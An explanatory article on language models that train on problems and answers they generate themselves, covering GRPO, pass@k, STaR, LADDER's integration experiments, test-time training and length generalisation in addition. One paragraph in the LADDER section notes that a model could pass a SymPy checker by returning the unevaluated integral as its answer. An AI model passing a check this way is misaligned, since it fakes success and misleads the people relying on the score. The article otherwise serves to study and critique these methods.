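# Language models that improve by practising on problems they write themselves: the measured gains and their limits

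## How a language model can train on its own answers

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Training changes what it produces by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Most training material is written by people and includes web pages, books and worked solutions. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained language models on material that the models wrote themselves. Suppose a small model tries to integrate x³eˣ and gets it wrong every time. A researcher prompts the same model to write easier integrals, and it writes xeˣ and a few dozen others. The model attempts those, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model then tries x³eˣ again. The questions are whether it can now solve the problem and, if so, how far the method can go. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) ran very nearly this experiment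 in *LADDER*.

Whether such a model has improved *itself* depends on how much outside help the term allows. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the loop run without people annotating or correcting as it goes, and that each round build on the one before. They allow outside parts, including a program that marks answers and even a separate teacher model. The experiments fit better with a definition of self-improvement as training in which a model's own outputs supply the problems, the answers or the grading. Under this definition, the second round doesn't have to achieve more than the first, and often it achieves less. The definition excludes training on practice material written by a stronger model, which researchers call distillation, because the gains are poor evidence of what the weaker model could have done alone.

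Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged also fall outside the definition. A model can reread its draft and fix a mistake, or a user can sample a hundred answers and keep the best, but neither makes the model better at the next problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, distinguishes these temporary gains from gains that persist in the weights, and holds that the quality of the self-generated signal limits the lasting gains.

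### The four parts of the loop

The training loop has a source of problems, a solver, a checker and a weight update. In most experiments, the model supplies some of these parts and people supply the rest.

The practice problems may come from people or from a generator, a model that is often a copy of the one being trained. When the generator alters a given problem, usually to make it easier, the new problem is called a variant. The target problem is the original, which the solver should be able to solve after training. The solver is the model that attempts the problems and learns from the results. The checker tests whether each attempt is right. For an integral, a program can differentiate the answer and compare it with the original function. For a formal proof, a proof assistant can verify every step. Where neither check is available, some researchers take a vote among the model's own attempts.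 The weight update then changes the solver based on the checker's results.

Most of the large gains come from constrained domains, where the kind of task stays fixed and answers are easy to check. In integration, for example, the model practises only on integrals, and a program can check each answer by differentiating it. No similar check exists for an essay on the causes of the First World War. Easy checking matters because the training loop has to judge thousands of answers without a person.

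### Turning verdicts into training

The usual way to update the model's weights is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For chatbots, the score had typically come from a second neural network that predicted which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its present name, replaced that network with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

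A model can train on its own answers without writing the problems itself. The training set in *Tulu 3* contained about 30,000 existing prompts, each with a known answer or a constraint that a program could test. The model with 8 billion weights improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set.

A bare score of 1 or 0 leaves something out. A correct answer to a problem the model always solves is no reason to change anything, while a correct answer to one it nearly always misses is worth reinforcing strongly. Older methods handled this by training another network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The solver makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward counts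 only relative to the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the general rule that, with a share p of correct attempts, the weight on a correct one grows as √((1 − p)/p), so rare successes get large weights.

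If none of the eight answers is right, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore 0, and the solver learns nothing, even though the checker graded every answer accurately. The same happens when all eight are right.

### Why a problem can be too hard to learn from

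How often that happens depends on the solve rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct. If the solve rate is p and the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. At a solve rate of 1% that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so a group of eight contains a success only about 8% of the time. GRPO learns from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and the chance of getting one varies enormously:

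| Solve rate | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A model can therefore still learn from a problem it solves 1% of the time. About one group in thirteen will contain a success, and that success will carry a large weight. With 64 attempts per problem, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 47% of groups will contain at least one. But harder problems quickly require many more attempts. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, 64 attempts will include a success only about 0.6% of the time, and if it never succeeds, more sampling won't help.

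The waste is large in practice. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of several sizes on mathematics and found that 28–45% of training batches gave no usable signal. Across 245 runs, how often this happened early in training accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. Neither result proves that the lack of signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will both fail more problems and score lower. But it follows from the arithmetic alone that a problem with no correct attempt provides no signal, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most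 call for new reasoning.

One way around this, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* describes, is to give the solver the opening of a reference solution and adjust its length until the solver can finish the rest. This works only if a solution already exists. He and colleagues instead added invented positive rewards to the average for a group of attempts that were all wrong. Every real attempt then falls below average, and the update pushes the solver away from all of them. They gained 4 to 6 percentage points over plain GRPO, but pushing the solver away from eight wrong answers does not identify the right one.

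Writing easier problems avoids both difficulties. A variant needs no reference solution, only a checker that works on both the variant and the target. If the model solves the variant 30% or 50% of the time, nearly every group of eight attempts produces a signal, including correct answers to imitate. These success rates do not guarantee that skill on the variants will transfer to the target problem.

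### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all the problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) shows how much small solve rates matter over 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 0.92 probability of solving it at least once, compared with 0.025 for a model that solves it 0.01% of the time.

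A gain in pass@1, the usual measure of accuracy, can therefore hide a loss in pass@k. For example, a model that solves one problem on half its attempts and another on 1% of them has an average pass@1 of 25.5% and an average pass@256 of about 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to 0.01%, pass@1 nearly doubles to 50%. Pass@256 falls to about 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

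Nobody can observe p directly, so pass@k has to be estimated. The standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from those n include at least one correct one. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With eight attempts, two of them correct, and k = 4, the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 68%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

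The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects pass@k is mixed. *DeepSeekMath* reports that it raised the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's answers but did not change pass@k. This suggests sharpening, in which the model gives more reliably the answers it could already give occasionally. In *AuXSpec* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to turn program specifications into conditions a computer can execute solved 33 problems that its starting model missed in 256 attempts, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Yang reports that, among nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported pattern of leading its starting model with few attempts and falling behind with more, and that one only narrowly. Yet in controlled runs from a single small model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the starting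 model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Pass@1 alone cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

### Earlier versions of the loop

The idea of a learner that sets its own exercises predates language models that could use it. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split one simulated agent into two "minds", Alice and Bob. In a small maze, Alice might move about, flip a light switch and stop. Bob then had to undo her actions or, in another version, repeat them from the start. Bob lost reward for every step he took, while Alice's reward was proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), the extra time Bob needed. She therefore did best by finding the simplest task that Bob could not yet complete, and the tasks grew harder as he improved. When the researchers replaced Alice with random moves in a long corridor,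 Bob learned a little at first but then did poorly because he never had to travel far.

Alice proposed each task by carrying it out, which showed that the end state was reachable, but a language model can write a question that has no answer.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models, but used existing questions with known answers instead of having the model write its own. The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion weights. It wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, retrained the original model on it, and repeated the cycle. The model improved for a number of rounds but eventually stopped solving any new training questions. This was the zero-signal problem again, and the researchers wrote that the method "cannot obtain any training signal from failed examples". To address this, they showed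 the model the correct answer to a failed question, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had not seen the answer.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 68.8% after the plain loop and 72.5% with hints. On GSM8K, its score rose from 3.1% to 10.1% with the plain loop and 10.7% with hints. On addition problems without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. The older and smaller GPT-2 could not begin improving even on arithmetic, because the first round needs some correct reasoning to keep. On a question with five options, a guess is right about one time in five, so checking only the final answer will let through some bad reasoning.

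*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) added the missing step of having the model write its own problems. The problems were programming puzzles, each a short Python function that sets a condition, and the solver must write code whose output meets it. A trivial example is to find the number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added. The model read some of 155 existing puzzles and wrote new ones in the same style. After duplicates, puzzles with errors and puzzles with trivial answers were filtered out, the model made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle. The researchers ran the attempts in Python and trained the model on those that worked.

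After two rounds, a model with 2.7 billion weights went from 7.5% to 20.6% on separate test puzzles, measured by pass@100. Some of that gain probably came from learning the puzzle format, since the untrained models had produced many invalid pairs of puzzle and solution. Most of it came in the first round, from only 25,000 examples. The second round used a million examples and added little, and the researchers stopped because of the cost. The same model reached 38.2% through distillation, when they trained it on puzzles and solutions from Codex, a much stronger model. Without the Python checker to filter out wrong solutions, the same training reached only 21.5%.

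Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did without an outside checker. They had Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, answer each question 32 times, and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on the reasoning that led to that answer. Training on real GSM8K questions, without the official answers, raised accuracy on a single attempt from 56.5% to 73.5%. Before this training, the model had already reached 74.4% when its most common answer was used, so the training had mostly taught it to give that answer in one attempt.

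They also let the model write the questions, starting from ten real examples and keeping only new questions on which the votes largely agreed. Accuracy rose to 66.2%, and the gain was a little over half of that from real questions. The gain was likely smaller because of the filter, since a model can usually already answer the questions on which its answers agree.

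## LADDER: learning integration from easier integrals

Integrating a function f means finding an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is f. Calculus courses teach several techniques for this, including substitution and integration by parts, but there is no easy rule for choosing between them, and a small change to a problem can make it much harder. Checking an answer by differentiating it is much easier than finding one. For this reason, Simonds and Yoshiyama, of the AI company Tufa Labs, used integration as the test case for LADDER in March 2025.

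LADDER is interesting for how the model learned, since integrals can be solved without a language model. In the comparisons in *Func-JEPA* (2026), SymPy, a free Python library for mathematics, solved 99.3% of 300 test integrals and all of another 30 harder ones.

### Writing the variants

The method starts with a problem the model can't solve and a library of transformations, which are instructions for altering an integral, such as lowering an exponent. Simonds and Yoshiyama sampled three to five transformations for each prompt and had the model write variants in batches of ten. To make the batches differ, they varied the persona in the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Each variant could then be used to generate more variants, producing a tree with the original problem at the root. Somewhere down the tree, the integrals should become easy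 enough for the model to solve.

Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a variant is easier than its parent. Simonds and Yoshiyama illustrate the tree with this example:

- Original: (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1)
- Level 1: x²/(x⁴ + 1)
- Level 2: 1/(x² + 1)

The denominator of the original is (x² + 1)², so one factor cancels and leaves 1/(x² + 1). Its antiderivative is arctan x, a standard result that students learn by heart. The level 2 variant is therefore the original problem again, with the algebra already done. The level 1 variant looks shorter than its parent but is much harder. To integrate it by hand, one has to factor x⁴ + 1 into (x² + √2x + 1)(x² − √2x + 1), split the fraction in two and integrate the pieces. The result is

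(1/(4√2)) ln[(x² − √2x + 1)/(x² + √2x + 1)] + (1/(2√2)) [arctan(√2x + 1) + arctan(√2x − 1)].

Simonds and Yoshiyama report that many variants were harder than intended and that about 8% were effectively unsolvable. A change that looks like a simplification can cause this. For example, x·e^(x²) has the antiderivative e^(x²)/2, but removing the factor x leaves e^(x²), which has no antiderivative in terms of ordinary functions.

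An unsolvable variant wastes effort but does little other harm, because the weights don't change when every attempt in a group fails. *RLVE* (2025) describes a way to avoid the waste, in which a program builds a random function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so an answer always exists. The drawback is that these integrals, unlike LADDER's variants, aren't derived from a target problem.

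### Checking the answers

Simonds and Yoshiyama checked answers numerically. The model had to write its answer F in SymPy notation, without the constant of integration. The checker picked five random points. At each point a, it compared F(a + 0.1) − F(a) with a numerical estimate of the integral of the integrand f from a to a + 0.1, and allowed a difference of up to 1%.

For f(x) = xeˣ and a = 1, the area under the curve from 1 to 1.1 is about 0.3004. The correct answer, F(x) = (x − 1)eˣ, gives the same value for F(1.1) − F(1). If the model omits the last step of integration by parts and answers F(x) = xeˣ, F(1.1) − F(1) is about 0.5863 and the answer fails.

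This check needs no worked solution, so it can grade variants that nobody has solved. Its 1% tolerance means it would accept 0.332x³ as an antiderivative of x², but this probably matters little for textbook integrals, because wrong answers are rarely within 1% at five random points. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which also uses integrals to study problems that models write, describes an exact version in which SymPy differentiates F and tests whether the result equals f.

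A bigger danger is that the checker could accept an answer even though the model hasn't integrated anything. SymPy treats an unevaluated integral as a valid expression, so a model could return the question as its answer, and a checker that evaluates expressions would mark it correct. Such a checker needs to filter out trivial answers, as LADDER's did.

Simonds and Yoshiyama trained the model with GRPO on variants that they generated before training and kept fixed. They left adjusting the difficulty during training to future work. LADDER is therefore a loop only in a limited sense, because the solver's improvement at integrals never led to better practice problems.

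### From 1% to 82%

The first experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with about 3 billion weights. Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 integrals, about half from university courses and half written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI. They chose problems that GPT-4o could solve and the small model could not. They randomly picked ten for training and used the other hundred for testing. Each training problem yielded about 500 variants.

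| Condition | Accuracy on the 100 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one attempt | 1% |
| Untrained model, ten attempts (pass@10) | 2% |
| Trained on the ten original problems | never above 3%, then 0% within 30 steps |
| Trained on about 5,000 variants | 82% |

Accuracy rose quickly over the first 250 training steps and then levelled off at about 82%. It also rose with the number of variants, though more slowly beyond 6,000.

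Chance can't explain a difference this large, because the standard error on a score of 82% with 100 problems is about 4 percentage points. Simple leakage from the test can't explain it either. Simonds and Yoshiyama searched for exact matches and found that five of the 5,000 variants also appeared in the test set, which could account for about five points. Exact matching misses duplicates written in a different form, such as (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) and 1/(x² + 1), but it would take an implausible number of these to produce most of the gain.

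The run without variants failed because the model almost never solved any of the ten originals, which left GRPO with almost no training signal. The later drop from 3% to 0% is a difference of only three test problems.

Simonds and Yoshiyama credit the success of the run on the variants to the gradual increase in difficulty of its problems. Easier problems were surely necessary, but there were also 500 times as many variants as originals. Perhaps any 5,000 integrals of moderate difficulty would have worked as well. A third run on randomly generated integrals, like those in *RLVE*, would have tested this.

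### How much of the gain was new skill?

The starting score of 1% is a poor measure of how much calculus Llama 3.2 3B could already do. The test left out problems the model could solve before training, presumably including the integrals of x² and cos x. It also left out problems that were too hard for GPT-4o. The model therefore learned to solve about four-fifths of the problems in one band of difficulty, which is a narrower achievement than going from solving 1% of undergraduate integration problems to solving 82%.

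Selecting problems that a model failed can also inflate a gain through luck. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will sometimes fail it during selection and then solve it later without having learned anything. The pass@10 result suggests that the test contained few such problems. The untrained model would have solved about 97% of them in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), but it solved only two problems out of a hundred.

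The answer format is harder to dismiss, because a model can find the right antiderivative and still fail by writing it in notation that SymPy can't read. Two months later, the same laboratory ran into this problem in a study of models that mark their own answers. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) found that another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, started with a low score on simple integrals mainly because of its formatting, and that its accuracy was 54% after allowing for that. The researchers marked their final results by hand so as not to mistake better notation for better integration. If Llama had the same trouble, some of its 99 failures were correct integrals in the wrong notation.

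Notation can't fully explain the improvement, though. If the untrained model could already do every test problem but wrote valid notation only one time in twenty, it would have solved about 40 of the hundred problems with ten attempts at each. If it had almost never written valid notation, it would have failed the easy variants too, and training would have had no correct answers to reinforce. But longer answers offer more chances for a slip, so notation may have hurt the model more on the test problems than on the variants. Marking a sample of the untrained model's answers by hand would show how large this effect was.

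The rest of the gain is a real improvement at integration, but the model probably didn't learn the techniques from scratch. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model produces, so any technique it strengthened must already have appeared in the model's attempts at some variant. A model trained on a large amount of text will have seen integration by parts many times. It seems to have lacked the ability to choose the right steps and carry them out reliably. The remaining failures fit this explanation, since the trained model still struggled with integrals that combine several techniques or need an unfamiliar substitution.

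Simonds and Yoshiyama argue that the gap between 2% at pass@10 and 82% after training shows "genuine acquisition" of mathematical ability and not just better sampling. Ten attempts are too few to establish that. Suppose the untrained model could solve each test problem once in a thousand tries. Its pass@10 would be about 1%, yet with 1,000 attempts per problem it would solve about 63 of the 100 problems. The comparison shows that training achieved far more than taking ten samples, but only much heavier sampling could show whether the untrained model was already able to produce the correct answers.

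### The MIT Integration Bee

The second experiment used the qualifying exam for the Integration Bee, an annual contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The exam has 20 questions and lasts 20 minutes. The model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights that had already trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. It therefore started with much more skill than Llama, some of it from this distillation.

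Simonds and Yoshiyama generated 9,000 variants of questions from the qualifying exams of 2010 to 2024. They asked for 70% of the variants to be easier than the questions they came from and 30% to be about as hard, after finding that the model learned better from this mix than from one that included harder problems. They stopped at two levels of variants because those at the third level were trivial and had little to do with the original question. They tested the model on the 2025 exam, and none of its questions appeared among the variants.

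Accuracy rose from 50% to 73%, averaged over three runs. GPT-4o scored 42%, and o1, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, scored 80%. The test has only 20 questions, so the 23-point gain amounts to between four and five questions. Averaging over three runs reduces the effect of luck in training, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few questions, which alone gives a standard error of about 10 points at a score of 73%. Notation is less of a concern than in the Llama experiment, because a model that starts at 50% can already write answers in an acceptable form.

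*MIT Integration Bee Hosts 44th Annual Competition* (2025), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives much higher human scores for the exam Simonds and Yoshiyama used than the 15% to 30% they give for most participants. The 53 entrants averaged 11.37 out of 20, or 57%, and three had perfect scores. The cutoff for qualifying was 14. The model was therefore slightly worse than the average entrant before training. Afterwards it averaged 14.6 correct answers, which would narrowly have qualified. The eventual winner, Karthik Vedula, prepared in a somewhat similar way, telling the newspaper he had practised on the past ten years of qualifying exams.

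### Practising on the exam question itself

For each question that the trained model still got wrong, Simonds and Yoshiyama generated about 800 variants of it and trained the model on them for 100 steps. This is test-time training on variants, in which the model practises for a specific problem before answering it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, had already used the idea on Olympiad problems in 2024. Simonds and Yoshiyama called their version TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning, although the abbreviation is now better known for a method that trains on majority votes.

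The model then solved three or four more questions, after 3 to 30 training steps on each. This raised the score from 73% to 90%, or 18 out of 20. The gain does not carry over from one question to the next. According to the code page for the method, Tufa Labs' *TTRL*, the method restores the original weights before starting on another question.

The 90% is also a different kind of score from the 73%. Simonds and Yoshiyama counted a question as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point during the 100 steps, and the checker picked out that answer. Even a model that learned nothing would benefit from this rule. If it made one attempt per step, with a 1% chance of success each time, it would have a 63% chance of solving the question at least once in 100 steps.

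This is a legitimate way to work on integrals, since checking an antiderivative doesn't require the answer key. It is a poor basis for comparison with o1, which had no checker. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge this difference and call the comparison only a general baseline, but they also say their model outperforms o1 at pass@1, which the scoring rule doesn't support.

LADDER includes a fairer comparison, in which the trained model made 100 attempts at each question without further training. It solved fewer questions this way than with test-time training. This is better evidence than the pass@10 comparison in the Llama experiment, because both methods had a checker and many tries. But the difference was only a few questions, and test-time training used far more computation. With a batch size of 128, 100 training steps involve at least 12,800 attempts at variants. If the model had a 0.1%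 chance of solving a question, 100 direct attempts would usually all fail, while 12,800 would almost certainly include a success. Practising on the variants may still have been the better use of the computation, but to test that, both methods would need the same amount.

Simonds and Yoshiyama also tried test-time training on the 7B model without the earlier LADDER training. After 100 steps, it could not solve any of the extra questions. They suggest that the model needs broad exposure to integrals before it can benefit from practice on a single one. This is plausible, but the model that succeeded had also had much more training in total, and they leave open whether a longer run of test-time training alone would have worked.

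Two questions remained unsolved, both of which Simonds and Yoshiyama call very difficult for an undergraduate. Question 13 asks for the integral of

e²ˣ(x² + x)/((xeˣ)⁴ + 1).

Substituting u = xeˣ, with du = (x + 1)eˣ dx, reduces the integral to that of u/(u⁴ + 1), and the answer is ½ arctan(x²e²ˣ). The hard part is spotting the substitution, which the smaller model was also bad at.

Question 12 may not have been the real exam question at all. Simonds and Yoshiyama print it as an endless nest of roots, with a cube root containing a fourth root, then a fifth root, and so on. In the official version that MIT (2025) published with the answers, the indices of the roots are 3/1, 4/2, 5/3, 6/4 and so on. The powers of x then add up neatly:

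1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/15 + … = 1.

The function is therefore x, and its integral is x²/2. With indices 3, 4, 5, 6, the powers add up to 2e − 5, or about 0.437, and the trick no longer works. If the model received the printed version, the question it failed was different from the one MIT set. But the error may be only in the write-up. Either way, five of the hundred points are in doubt.

### What came from outside the model

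Simonds and Yoshiyama describe the improvement as happening without human supervision. No person graded the practice answers, but people and other models supplied much of the rest.

| Part of the experiment | Supplied by the model | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problems | Nothing | University courses and GPT-4o for Llama; past MIT exams for the 7B model |
| Practice problems | The variants | The prompts, the number of levels and the mix of difficulties |
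| Answers | All attempts | The required notation |
| Marking | Nothing | The numerical checker and the filters against trivial answers |

The checker is the most important outside contribution, because it can mark answers to any integral the model invents. The starting problems matter too, because they kept the practice close to the kind of integral in the test. In the Llama experiment, GPT-4o also helped decide which problems were suitable.

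Tufa Labs has published its code for generating variants, but no independent group appears to have repeated the Llama experiment. Simonds and Yoshiyama expected the approach to work in other fields with reliable checkers, such as programming and formal proof. Later experiments have tested parts of the idea, with some changes.

### Variants in other kinds of problem

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) keeps the question but makes its format easier. It takes problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts and turns them into multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. What the model learns on these carries over to the original open-ended problems and to separate test sets. Lucky guesses give the model some correct answers to learn from, but some of those answers come with bad reasoning. Unlike LADDER, the method requires someone to know the correct answer so that it can be listed among the options.

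In *Question Begets Question* (2026), Bao, Wang and colleagues studied which problems are worth varying. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the variants and their answers, so the experiment falls outside the definition of self-improvement. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini varied problems that Qwen had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. Qwen's accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 contests rose from 5.6% to 16.5%. About four points of that gain came from an initial stage in which Qwen was trained on worked solutions from GPT-5-mini.

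When Bao and colleagues used variants of problems that the model had solved only 1 to 7 times, accuracy reached 14.2% halfway through training and then fell to about 11.4%, no better than training on the original contest problems. Each result comes from a single training run and the test has only 60 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain. LADDER starts with problems the model can't solve at all but uses easier variants of them, while Bao and colleagues asked for variants of similar difficulty. In both cases, the model mostly practised on problems it had a chance of solving.

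Bao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 0% to 5.3% on 499 problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts before the variant training. They present this as success on harder problems the model had never trained on, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. The model could therefore probably solve some of the 499 already, and its score would have risen above zero on a second try without further training. Second, judging by the numbers, the 499 belong to the same set of 1,005 past problems that supplied the worked solutions for the initial stage. If so, the model had already studied solutions to nearly all of them.

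The most direct follow-up to LADDER's test-time training is *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), which applied the idea to competitive programming and removed the need for a checker on the target problem. Qwen3-8B acts as both generator and solver, with a separate set of added weights for each role. The generator reads the target problem and writes a related one, along with a program that solves it. It then rewrites the problem statement to match what the program actually does. Running the program on test inputs produces the correct outputs, which are used to check solutions to the practice problem.

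This method also trains the generator, which LADDER does not. If s is the solver's success rate on a practice problem, the generator's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The difficulty of the practice problems can therefore change as the solver improves.

One target problem gives a list of numbers and asks, for each number, for the largest possible greatest common divisor of a group of K numbers that includes it. The generator wrote three practice problems:

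- Find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list.
- For every divisor, count how many numbers in the list it divides.
- For each number, find its largest divisor that divides at least K numbers in the list.

The last of these is the target problem reworded, much as 1/(x² + 1) was the original integral in LADDER's example. The rewording contains the main idea of the solution, so a solver that has practised it only has to recognise that the two problems are the same.

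Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on problems that the untrained model solved at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time. With no checker to filter the final answers, accuracy rose by 35 percentage points, and most of the improvement came within the first 10 training steps. The gains were concentrated in problems that the untrained model already solved more than 10% of the time. On harder problems, the improvement was about zero, and when a reliable checker picked out correct answers, the untrained model did slightly better than the trained one.

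This result is hard to reconcile with LADDER's success on the Integration Bee. A model that solves a question 10% of the time will almost never fail it 100 times in a row. So any exam question that LADDER solved through test-time training, but not in 100 direct attempts, must have had a solve rate well below 10%, the range where practice did not help in programming.

Scoring may explain part of the difference. LADDER counted a question as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point in 100 steps, while Yoshiyama and colleagues measured the average accuracy of eight final answers. If training raised a solve rate from 0.1% to 3%, the question would probably count as solved in LADDER, but the average accuracy would barely change. Practice may also transfer more easily in integration, where a few techniques cover many problems. The programming study is stronger evidence because it uses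 131 benchmark problems rather than one 20-question exam. In that study, practice made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that problems it almost never solves will probably require outside information or a much stronger search for solutions.

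## Small transformers that extend addition from 10 digits to 100

Simonds and Yoshiyama could ask their model for easier integrals, but they had no reliable way of getting them. Difficulty is easier to control in addition, because adding two 11-digit numbers is slightly harder than adding two 10-digit numbers, and a program can write as many problems of either length as needed. Researchers can therefore raise the difficulty one digit at a time and see how far a model gets.

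Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, usually fail without help on problems much longer than those they trained on. A small transformer that adds 10-digit numbers perfectly may get many 11-digit sums right but nearly all 20-digit sums wrong. The ability to solve longer problems than those in the training data is called length generalisation. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) extended this ability in small steps. Their model answered sums slightly longer than any it had trained on, trained on its own answers, and repeated this until it could add 100-digit numbers.

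A program drew the numbers at random and the model supplied the answers, whereas LADDER's model wrote its own problems. In the basic version, nothing checked the answers.

### One round of training

The model had 14 million weights, about 200 times fewer than the smaller model in LADDER, and it started with no knowledge of language or arithmetic. Lee and colleagues first trained it on 2 million correctly answered sums of 1 to 16 digits. Each later round then went as follows:

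1. A program writes 50,000 new sums, one digit longer than the longest so far.
2. The current model answers each sum once.
3. The answers join the training data as if they were correct, alongside the original sums and the answers from earlier rounds.
4. The model trains for another 1,500 steps, with half of its examples coming from the newest batch.

The main run began at 16 digits and added one digit per round, reaching 100 digits in round 84 with accuracy still nearly perfect. The abstract gives the starting point as 10 digits, which is where several of the other runs began.

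In this run, all the numbers were written backwards, units first, so 85513 + 68719 = 154232 became 31558 + 91786 = 232451. This makes addition much easier for a model that writes from left to right, because each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry. In the ordinary order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last column. For example, 49999 + 50000 starts with a 9, but 49999 + 50001 starts with a 1.

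### How a small error rate grows

Without a checker, the model's wrong answers become training data too. Zhang and Parkes (2023) called this danger "error avalanching" in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, an earlier experiment on addition. Their model had 582 million weights and was given correct answers only for sums of up to 6 digits. It used step-by-step reasoning to answer longer sums, then trained to give those answers directly. To catch mistakes, Zhang and Parkes took a majority vote over five guesses, each made after a different number of reasoning steps. They also threw out any sum for which a + b and b + a gave different answers.

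This kept the loop going for 22 rounds, until accumulated errors ended it. The final model scored at least 98% on sums of up to 29 digits, 52% at 32 digits, and 0% at 35 digits or more.

A toy calculation shows how such a collapse can happen. Let e be the share of wrong labels in a given round. In the next round, the model makes some new mistakes because the sums are longer, and it also repeats some of what it learned from the old ones:

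e_next = c + a × e

Here c is the rate of new mistakes, and a is the number of wrong labels that each old one leads to in the next round. Suppose c is 0.1%, so that the first round's labels are 99.9% correct. What happens next depends on a:

| Value of a | Wrong labels, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
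| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 11% | 87% |

If a is below 1, the error rate settles at c/(1 − a) and the loop can run for a long time. If a is above 1, the error rate grows each round, and even a very low initial error rate only delays the collapse.

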